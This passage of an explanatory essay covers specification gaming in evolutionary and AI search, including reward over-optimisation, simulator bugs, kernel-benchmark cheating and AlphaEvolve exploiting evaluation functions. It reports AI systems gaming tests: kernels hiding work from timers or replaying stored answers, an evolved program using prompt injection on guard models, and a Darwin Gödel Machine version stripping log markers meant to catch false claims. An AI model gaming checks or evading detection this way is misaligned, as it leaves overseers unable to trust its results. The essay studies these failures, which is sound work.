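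This objection is correct, but it doesn't remove the advantage of novelty search. A designer who chooses final position as the descriptor has to know that position matters, but doesn't have to know the route through the maze. The closeness score also used final position, and it failed in 37 of 40 runs. The designer still needs some idea of which differences are useful, and this may be hard to work out for an ambitious goal.

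Novelty search also still uses the objective to choose the result, even though it doesn't use it to choose parents. It has to check whether each candidate has reached the goal so that it can stop when one does. The novelty-only search of Conti and colleagues instead ran for a fixed number of generations and returned the network with the highest reward it had found.

Despite the title of *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than searching with an objective. They suggest using an objective to refine what novelty search finds. Their creature study in the same year included distance travelled as a selection criterion.

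The experiments give good reason to stop selecting by score alone when the score is deceptive and the possible behaviours are limited. They give much less support to the claim about very ambitious goals, because crossing a maze and walking a few metres are modest tasks, and the researchers knew which features to record. Some goals may be too ambitious for either kind of search.

### Choosing a method

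The best choice depends on why the search is stuck, what the designer wants to get from it, and how much each trial costs.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The score keeps improving and no better behaviour is known | Selection by score | The search may stop at a local optimum without any obvious sign |
| The score leads to a dead end, the possible behaviours are limited, and any solution will do | Novelty search | It is poor at refining a solution |
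| The score may be deceptive, but a high final score matters | Score first, with more novelty when progress stops | The designer has to set how quickly novelty increases |
| The designer wants good solutions of many kinds, described by a few features | MAP-Elites | The number of cells multiplies with each added feature |
| The designer wants variety but has no natural way to divide the features into cells | Novelty with local competition | It has more settings and is harder to predict |
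| Each trial is slow or costly | BEACON or a similar model-based search | The model has to predict outcomes reasonably well from few trials |

None of these methods corrects a faulty measure. MAP-Elites may keep a real jumper in one cell and a motionless tower in another, but within each cell it still keeps whichever candidate scores highest on the faulty measure.

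## How a wider search reaches unintended behaviours

MAP-Elites and novelty search test candidates that a search by score alone might never reach, and some of those candidates may be exploits. The program returns an exploit to the designer only if its search covers the exploit and a separate selection step then picks it.

### Coverage

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, and a program draws n candidates independently. The chance that it draws at least one exploit is

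1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

This is about 10 per cent for 1,000 candidates, 63 per cent for 10,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 100,000. A designer who tries 1,000 random candidates in a simulator and sees nothing odd has therefore learned very little about what a run of 100,000 will contain.

Real searches don't draw candidates independently, because offspring resemble their parents, so the variety of candidates matters as well as their number. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of candidate, and exploits make up 1 per cent of one kind and none of the others. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. A narrow search that settles on one kind at random has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the kind with exploits, however long it runs. A wide search that spreads 1,000 trials evenly tests ten candidates of each kind, so it has about a 10 per cent chance of testing an exploit. With 100,000 trials,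 it is almost certain to test one.

The narrow search still isn't safe, because one run in 100 settles on the kind with the exploits, and that run will probably test an exploit within a few hundred trials.

A search guided by a score can also find an exploit that random sampling would almost never produce. For example, Sims's falling creatures scored slightly higher with each bit of extra height, so selection by speed could build a very tall one in many small steps. In such cases, the exploit's rate among random candidates is a poor guide to how likely the search is to find it.

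### Selection

Now suppose that 99 per cent of candidates behave as intended, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 per cent score by unintended means, with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. If Z is a standard normal variable, the unintended share among candidates that score above t is

0.01 × P(Z > t − 2) / [0.01 × P(Z > t − 2) + 0.99 × P(Z > t)].

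In the last column of the table, we assume that an intended behaviour is worth its score to the designer and an unintended one is worth nothing.

| Cut-off | Candidates above it | Unintended share | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 18% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.29% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.026% | 88% | 0.5 |

Every row uses the same candidates, and only the cut-off changes. At an exact score of s, the odds that a candidate is unintended are e^(2s − 2) to 99, so each extra point of score multiplies those odds by about 7.4. The average worth rises at first because a higher cut-off removes poor candidates of the intended kind. It falls later because most of the remaining candidates are unintended.

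The share of unintended candidates doesn't always rise with the cut-off. If their scores had the same distribution as the others', their share would stay at 1 per cent at every cut-off. But their share can rise without a higher average score, as long as a few of them score extremely well. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, they would make up 7 per cent of the candidates above 2, 33 per cent of those above 3 and 88 per cent of those above 4.

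Drawing more candidates and keeping only the best one increases both coverage and selection. In the table's example, the best of several hundred candidates is about equally likely to be intended or unintended, and the best of several thousand is usually unintended.

### Measured over-optimisation curves

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 work on language models, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way. A reward model with 6 billion parameters produced this score and also labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, then optimised the scores these smaller models gave.

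They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. For best-of-n it is

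KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. This 60-fold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

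Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. When a larger language model wrote the answers, the gold score started higher but improved less, and it peaked at almost the same divergence as with a smaller model.

The selection example reproduces the rise and fall in the gold score, but it isn't a model of Gao and colleagues' data. Independent, normally distributed errors can't make the gold score fall, so the researchers mainly suspect that answers unlike those in the training data cause the drop. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Strong selection favours these overlong answers, much as a high cut-off favours the unintended candidates in the table.

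*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

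Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. In their theoretical model, the average improvement in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise this limit. They therefore recommend increasing K roughly in line with log(pM).

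One experiment tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

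A designer can't find the best stopping point from the score being optimised, because that score may keep rising after the gold score has peaked. Researchers could locate the peak in these experiments only because a second judge supplied the gold score. That judge was also a model in each case, so the curves don't reflect any mistakes people would make when judging answers.

### Energy from faults in the simulator

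Some of the clearest exploits come from physics simulators, which advance time in small steps and make a small error at each one. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, a simple rule that treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but the errors could add up when movement was fast, and some of his swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

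A simple case explains why twitching paid. Suppose a body part swings back and forth f times a second, like a weight on a spring, with no friction. Each Euler step of length Δt multiplies its energy by

1 + (2πfΔt)².

With 1,000 steps a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent more energy each second, while one that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50 each second. The simulated water in Sims's work would have absorbed some of this energy, but the fastest movements would still have gained the most.

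Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. After he repaired these faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving.

Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots extra energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

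A longer time step lets a falling body sink deeper into the ground. At 1 metre per second, it can sink 1 millimetre during a step of a thousandth of a second, and 1 centimetre during a step of a hundredth. If the ground pushes back like a compressed spring, ten times the depth releases 100 times the energy. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size of the robots, changed how the program calculated the time step, and added damping where robots touched the ground.

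### The six-legged robot

An unexpected behaviour can also teach a designer something useful about the machine. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage without working out what had broken. They planned to find thousands of ways of walking in simulation, then let the damaged robot try the most promising ones. This is the robot that surprised the team by walking on its elbows.

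The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers controlled its gait. The objective was walking speed. The descriptor was the share of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground. MAP-Elites divided each share into five levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the grid contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

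When the real robot slowed down, it used the grid as follows:

1. It chose a gait by weighing the predicted speed against the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. It tried the gait and measured its actual speed.
3. It corrected its predictions for that gait and for others with similar foot contact.
4. It repeated these steps until a gait reached at least 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicted for any gait.

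The table compares the median speeds after this process with those of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about 66 seconds. When Cully and colleagues applied a similar trial-and-error method directly to the 36 control numbers, without the grid, it did not find a working gait.

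The elbow gait filled a cell the team had expected to stay empty, the one for robots whose feet never touched the ground. The robot held itself up on its elbows, which the descriptor did not record. The gait did not depend on a physics error like the one that helped Sims's swimmers. The result showed the team that a robot with no foot contact could still be touching the ground. The gait also suited the grid's purpose of collecting alternatives in case the usual gaits failed.

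A search for speed alone would probably not have returned the elbow gait, because a faster robot walking on its feet would have displaced it. MAP-Elites kept the gait because the algorithm compares scores only within each cell, and the robots that used their feet were in other cells. An exploit with an unusual descriptor would be kept for the same reason. A quality-diversity search can combine this wide coverage with strong selection, since 40 million trials spread over 13,000 filled cells average about 3,000 per cell.

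Trials on the real robot gave some protection against simulator exploits. A gait that was fast only because of a simulator fault would have been slow in reality, and the robot would have lowered its prediction for that gait and tried another.

### Is open-ended search the cause?

Many famous exploits came from ordinary searches for a high score. Sims selected his swimmers for speed, and Feldt's aircraft controllers got perfect scores through an overflow. Lehman and colleagues also describe a team at the University of Freiburg that used a simple evolutionary algorithm to raise the score in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The evolved player found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the points pile up without starting the next level. This raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million.

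In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One student evolved a player to win games rather than to explore new ways of playing, and it won many of them by placing its mark extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

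Quality-diversity searches have produced surprises too. One team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper, expecting that the arm could only push the box. But the search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, which let the arm pick the box up.

We can't tell from these stories which kind of search produces more exploits. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the projects in which nothing strange happened. They also say that practical projects most often select by a score. If 95 per cent of projects selected by a score and every project were equally likely to produce an exploit, about 95 per cent of the stories would still come from score-driven search.

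Novelty search favours an exploit only when its behaviour is new, and how strongly it does so depends on the descriptor. Suppose the descriptor is final position, all earlier creatures finished within 10 metres of the start, and a collision error throws one creature 500 metres. That creature lands at least 490 metres from every earlier finish, so its novelty score is very high. Landing there again would soon stop being new, but the same error might throw creatures to many other places, and the search could spend most of its time on creatures thrown this way.

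The tower that scored well on Krčah's first height measure would do badly in this search. It finishes where it started, as many useless creatures do, so its final position is not new. But the tower could still be chosen if the designer picked the candidate with the greatest height from everything the novelty search had tested.

A fair test would run both kinds of search in the same simulator, with the same known faults, possible candidates and number of trials. Researchers would count how often each search tested an exploit and how often it returned one. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. In their maze and walking experiments, Lehman and Stanley compared how well the methods solved a task, not how often they exploited a fault.

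Gao and colleagues compared two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, on the same problem. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. At the same reward model score, the results looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before that score fell. This suggests that the choice of search method matters less than how far it pushes the score. However, both methods were driven by a score, so the comparison doesn't show whether this applies to searches for novelty.

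There is no good evidence that open-ended search is the main cause of exploits. It can cover more behaviours, so a designer has reason to expect more kinds of surprise, but a strong search for a high score can find exploits without being open-ended.

### Foreseeing and controlling an open-ended search

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search may be harder to foresee and control, which is different from claiming that it produces more exploits. They distinguish between the designer's aim, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. These can differ in any search, but the reward in a score-driven search is usually a direct attempt to describe the aim, while in an open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good.

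Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if its aim had been to produce intelligence. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction rather than intelligence itself. Humans pursue things such as food and sex, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Now eating can lead to obesity, and birth control can separate sex from reproduction. Someone who knew only the original reward would have struggled to predict any of this.

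Small changes early in such a process can also have large effects later, especially when many agents adapt to one another. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

There is also evidence that some control is possible, since breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Other attempts to steer living systems went badly. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeding is closer to a search in which a person selects every generation, which nobody could do in the places where the bees and toads spread.

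Ecoffet and colleagues argue that departing from the original reward can be good, because much of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on humans not devoting themselves entirely to reproduction. A safety test that counted every departure as a failure would therefore reject some good behaviour.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of foresight more formally. It uses a definition in which an open-ended system keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at some point, the system will always go on to produce things the observer finds harder to predict. Learnability means that observers predict better after seeing more of the system's history.

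This definition implies that nobody can foresee everything the system will produce. This alone does not make the system dangerous, since a program that composed an endless variety of harmless tunes could also meet the definition. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a conflict with human values, but they are concerned that a safety check made today may reveal little about what the system produces later.

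They contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what the system will do. Knowing the reward helps only to a degree, since Krčah knew exactly what his second height measure rewarded and the upturned poles still surprised him.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a three-way trade-off, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They support this with arguments and reports of incidents, not measurements. In one incident, an AI agent condensed its working memory, losing an instruction to ask first, and then began deleting a user's emails. The agent was carrying out an ordinary task, so the incident is evidence about the risks of long-running agents, not about searches for novelty.

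One of the opposing views Sheth and colleagues consider is that open-ended methods can make systems safer, for example by generating many different tests that expose weaknesses. Similarly, a varied collection of gaits helped the six-legged robot cope with damage. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the same methods may produce failures outside the range anyone has tested.

Some argue that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and so regulate themselves, but Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a less restricted setting. Others object that safety limits could be ineffective or remove the benefits of open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want risks studied before large-scale deployment, not broad limits on development.

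The argument about control is most convincing for systems that keep changing while people use them. It is much weaker for a MAP-Elites run that stays in a simulator, stops after a fixed number of trials and returns a grid of gaits for the designer to inspect. The designer may not foresee these gaits, but can test one before putting it on a robot.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two experiments that could replace some of this argument with evidence. Researchers could copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random choices, and measure how far their results diverge. They could also test whether MAP-Elites can fill certain cells with good candidates without ever finding a high-scoring candidate in any forbidden cell. Their paper reports no results from either experiment, and Sheth and colleagues still list safety benchmarks for open-ended systems as future work.

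## Speed and score targets when language models write the programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary search for computer programs. As in Sims's work, candidates that score well become parents, but here a language model makes the mutations. It reads a parent's code and writes an altered version, so a single mutation can change many lines in a coordinated way.

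### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a description of the problem in words, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that runs each new program and returns its score. According to Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one or more parents from the stored programs, favouring high scores.
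2. Put their code into a prompt, along with the problem description and any advice from the user.
3. Ask the language model for an altered program.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes this as the usual design for such systems, which repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

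AlphaEvolve combines MAP-Elites with an "island model" to keep one family of programs from taking over the population, as one did in Sims's runs. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, so an unusual approach on one island has time to improve before it competes with the others. This gives less protection against exploits, because AlphaEvolve uses scores to select the programs to exchange, and a high-scoring exploit on one island can soon reach all of them.

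The choice of language model also affects variety. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones. They suggest that the cheaper models produced ideas that were worse on average but more varied.

In most of this work, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for a mathematical object, rather than writing the object down directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects.

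This makes good use of an expensive model, but it also tests the scoring rule millions of times, so even a very rare exploit may turn up.

### What a speed-up measures

Program speed is a popular target because a computer can measure it automatically. Much of the recent work concerns kernels, the short programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. The language model receives a working reference program, usually written with the PyTorch software library, and has to write a faster kernel with the same output. A typical score is

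s = (old time) / (new time),

provided that the outputs match on some test inputs. A kernel that fails this check scores zero.

If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 5, the speed-up is 2.0. The table shows three ways to get that score.

| What the new kernel does | Actual time | Time the timer records | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does all the work more efficiently | 5 ms | 5 ms | 2.0 |
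| Skips half the work, and the tests don't detect it | 5 ms | 5 ms | 2.0 |
| Does all the work at the old speed, half of it outside the timer's view | 10 ms | 5 ms | 2.0 |

The third kernel saves the user no time. It could score much higher, because the ratio grows without limit as the recorded time approaches zero. If it hid 9.9 of its 10 milliseconds, it would score 100. A real improvement soon reaches a limit, because the processor still has to read the data and write the result.

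The score also depends on the old time. If the designer runs the reference in a slow mode that takes 20 milliseconds instead of 10, every kernel's score doubles. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected for this by comparing kernels with a reference that used TF32, a faster but less precise number format.

### The CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary selection to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

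Outside programmers ran some of the published kernels and could not reproduce the gains. One reported that a kernel was about three times slower than the PyTorch version.

Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory. In some cases, this fault let kernels avoid the check for correct output. The company said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its claims. As with Feldt's aircraft controllers, the error was in the code that measured the result, and it could not be detected from the score alone.

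### What later kernel studies found

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) sorts kernel exploits into three groups. Some run work in parallel where the timer doesn't record it, some reuse stored results, and others change the test environment. Several studies have counted such exploits.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels for KernelBench, a standard set of tasks. The timer measured only the processor's main queue of work. In the first version of the training, 82 of 250 kernels moved their work to other queues, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. Those 82 kernels could have produced nearly all of the apparent gain. If the 18-fold figure was a plain average and the other 168 kernels were 1.5 times as fast as the reference, the 82 would have needed an average measured speed-up of about 52-fold.

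Outside users found that other kernels in the same study returned before computing their output. Some changed the task's settings, such as how much data to process in one batch.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports 589 rejected submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. The most common types were:

- **Lower precision:** 259 kernels (6.4 per cent) calculated with less precise numbers than the task required, then converted the result back.
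- **Altered timing:** 134 (3.3 per cent) replaced the functions that measured time.
- **Hidden work:** 100 (2.5 per cent) used queues that the timer did not record.
- **Stored answers:** 67 (1.6 per cent) saved correct results during the correctness check and returned them again during the timing.

Lower precision is the hardest of these to classify. The kernel is faster, and its output is close enough to pass the test. A user who can tolerate the error might be happy with it, and then the designer doesn't need to reject it. If the user needs full precision, the test is too loose. By contrast, a kernel that alters the timer is useless to any user who wants speed.

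*KernelBench-Verified* added hidden tests with four kinds of input data, in addition to the faster reference. It then audited 453 kernels, written by five models, that passed these tests and still beat the reference, and confirmed six exploits.

| Study | What it counted | Share with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | Kernels in early training that used the timing fault | 82 of 250 (32.8%) |
| *SOL-ExecBench* | All submissions from its agents | 589 (14.5%) |
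| *KernelBench-Verified* | Winning kernels that had passed stricter tests | 6 of 453 (1.3%) |

These figures do not show that exploits became rarer between 2025 and 2026, because the first study counted one fault in a system under training, and the last counted only what remained after better tests had removed other kernels.

Some unintended kernels have correct outputs and accurate timings. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that called the existing library routine, then passed its output through a new kernel that only copied it, added zeros or multiplied by one. Such a program is no faster than the reference and should score about 1.0 at best, so it is surprising that training would favour it.

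*Kevin* (2025) offers an explanation. When a model can't write a correct kernel, copying the reference may be the only behaviour that earns anything. Many reinforcement learning programs also rescale the rewards within a group of attempts, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts earn 0 and one copy earns 1. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the copy's rescaled reward is

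(1 − 0.0625) / 0.24 ≈ 3.9.

If eight of the 16 attempts had earned 1, each of those eight would have a rescaled reward of only 1.0. Training therefore favours a successful attempt more strongly when fewer attempts succeed.

*Kevin* switched to a more capable model, but some problems remained. On tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel, the new model combined only the simple ones and left the compute-heavy operation to PyTorch. After that, any answer that used PyTorch's own operations received zero reward.

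### An area smaller than the proven minimum

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the set-up. In one case, the score looked reasonable but relied on a false assumption about the shape of a curve.

A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges. Its edge density ρ is the fraction of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the fraction of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find how low the triangle density can be in a very large graph for each value of ρ.

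When ρ is 1/2, a graph needs no triangles. The points can form two equal groups, with edges only between the groups. When ρ is 2/3, three equal groups are best, and 2/9 of the triples are triangles. The mathematician Alexander Razborov proved the answer for every density. Between 1/2 and 2/3 the minimum is

C(ρ) = (1 − u)(2 + u)² / 18, where u = √(4 − 6ρ).

Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphs. Each graph gave one point on a chart, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis. The evaluation function joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area under them, which the search had to minimise.

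The true curve bulges upwards between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, so a straight line between its ends passes below it. Halfway along, at ρ = 7/12, the line is at 0.111, but no large graph with that edge density can have a triangle density below about 0.119. The area under the line is 1/54, or 0.0185, while the area under the true curve is 0.0194. A search could therefore reduce the area in this interval by about 5 per cent by supplying only the two end graphs.

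AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines drawn by the evaluation function cut off as much of the curve as possible, and the total area fell below the proven minimum. The error came from those lines, since every graph was real. The researchers noticed quickly because they already knew the best possible area. On an unsolved problem, they might have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

Their repair used two facts about the minimum: it never falls as ρ rises, and it rises at most three times as fast as ρ. From each point, the new evaluation function drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true minimum can't lie above any of these lines, so the area under all of them is at least the true area.

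At ρ = 7/12, with only the two end graphs, the line from the left is at 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and the line from the right is at 0.222. The new score uses the lower value, 0.222, which is well above the true minimum of 0.119. A gap between graphs now makes the score worse, and the search can improve it only by finding a good graph in the gap. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

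### Conditions tested at sampled points

Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, but a program usually checks a finite number. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluation function tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(1000πx)

equals zero at all 1,001 test points, so it passes. Everywhere else it is negative, and halfway between neighbouring test points it falls to −1.

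A similar fault spoiled the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted. They wanted a function f that made this ratio as large as possible:

(the smallest value of ∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluation function estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates to score above the proven limit.

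Suppose a function has a spike 1,000 units high and 0.0001 wide, so the spike's true area is 0.1. A program that estimates the area by sampling the function every 0.01 units and multiplying each height by 0.01 gets 10 if a sample lands on the spike and zero if none does. A search that can move the spike can place it to produce either error.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with bounded heights and steps of fixed width. A program can calculate the integrals of such functions exactly from the step heights. The restriction excludes some legitimate functions, but it worked well on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved several known bounds.

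They anticipated a fault of this kind when they looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders may meet only very far away, where rounding errors could make a near miss look like contact, so they required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units.

More precise checking takes longer. On another problem, a fast check that used rounded numbers was easier to exploit than a slower one that used exact fractions, but it allowed a search to test more candidates in the same time.

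Incomplete tests can also hide differences between programs that don't exploit the tests. One task given to AlphaEvolve was to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3 tiles, or 45 for n = 36. The evaluation function tested only perfect squares, and AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of them. Some generated the tiling directly, while others reached it without using the underlying principle. One program with a perfect score gave inconsistent results for other values of n.

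An unexpected result may instead mean that the designer made a mathematical mistake. For one problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the exact range of constants for which an inequality held, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested a slightly larger range. The researchers had assumed that certain extreme cases were possible. Those cases needed an odd number of real values, all equally far from zero, to add up to zero, which is impossible unless every value is zero. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities the researchers proposed for the larger range.

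### Hidden constraints and unexpected types

Designers discover many constraints only when a search breaks them. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months, creating more than 2,300 experiments in geometry, combinatorics and probability. They usually knew their goal, but they recognised many of their requirements for a solution only after seeing some results. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

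Some programs raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data. An evaluation function written for one type, such as a number or a list, may give a meaningless result for another. In one experiment, the evolved program created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it.

This could work even though AlphaEvolve was unable to edit the evaluation function. The experiments used Python, where getting an object's length runs code that belongs to the object. If the candidate supplied the object, the evaluation function's result depended partly on code that the search could change.

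The system included a second language model that checked for known faults before each run, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. Bäuerle and colleagues call them a frequent failure but don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments they affected. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and messages, and the researchers studied their own company's system.

Some of the mathematicians' scores also gave the search too little guidance. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search quickly found an easy solution and then stopped improving, because the score didn't show whether a failed attempt with fewer planes had come close. The mathematician asked about giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, which seemed a natural choice, but warned that cutting 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them.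 A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, so that near misses would guide the search but complete solutions would still score highest.

### What changes when the proposer can read code

AlphaEvolve's graphs arose in much the same way as Krčah's upturned poles. In both cases the designer wrote a plausible formula, an unintended solution scored better on it than the intended one, and selection by score led the search towards that solution. This required no understanding of what the designer wanted. Georgiev and colleagues had not even told AlphaEvolve that its lists of numbers represented graphs.

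Attacks on the test itself also predate language models. Lehman and colleagues, for example, describe an evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers. But a language model can make such attacks easier to find.

One reason is that a program can affect more of the test than a simulated creature can. Sims's creatures could raise their scores only by moving in the simulated world. A kernel runs on the same computer as the code that checks and times it, and can sometimes change that code's data or functions.

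A language model can also make several related changes at once. In the earlier example of a creature stuck at falling over, two genes had to change by a large amount together, which happened in about one mutation in 70,000. Random mutation faces a similar obstacle in producing a false list type, because the program must define the type, change its length and return it, and none of these steps raises the score alone. A language model can write all three in one edit.

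A language model can also use what it has learned about how tests work. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in a logic puzzle in which three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind the first door. An evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

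AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee $110 if the guards followed their rules. They earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models playing the guards often misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The language model wrote in its notes that the guards' mistakes were the main obstacle, then proposed "prompt injection", writing text that overrides another model's instructions. The final program told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, and it earned $110 every time.

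This last step was an exploit because it relied on a fault in the simulated guards. It came after a legitimate solution that deserved full marks. A more reliable simulation of the guards would have given that solution $110 and left nothing to gain from the exploit.

A user can tell a language model not to exploit a test, which was impossible with Sims's random mutations, but the model may do it anyway. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps earlier versions as possible parents for new ones. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop it from claiming to have run software tests when it had not. Their scoring method used markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been told not to.

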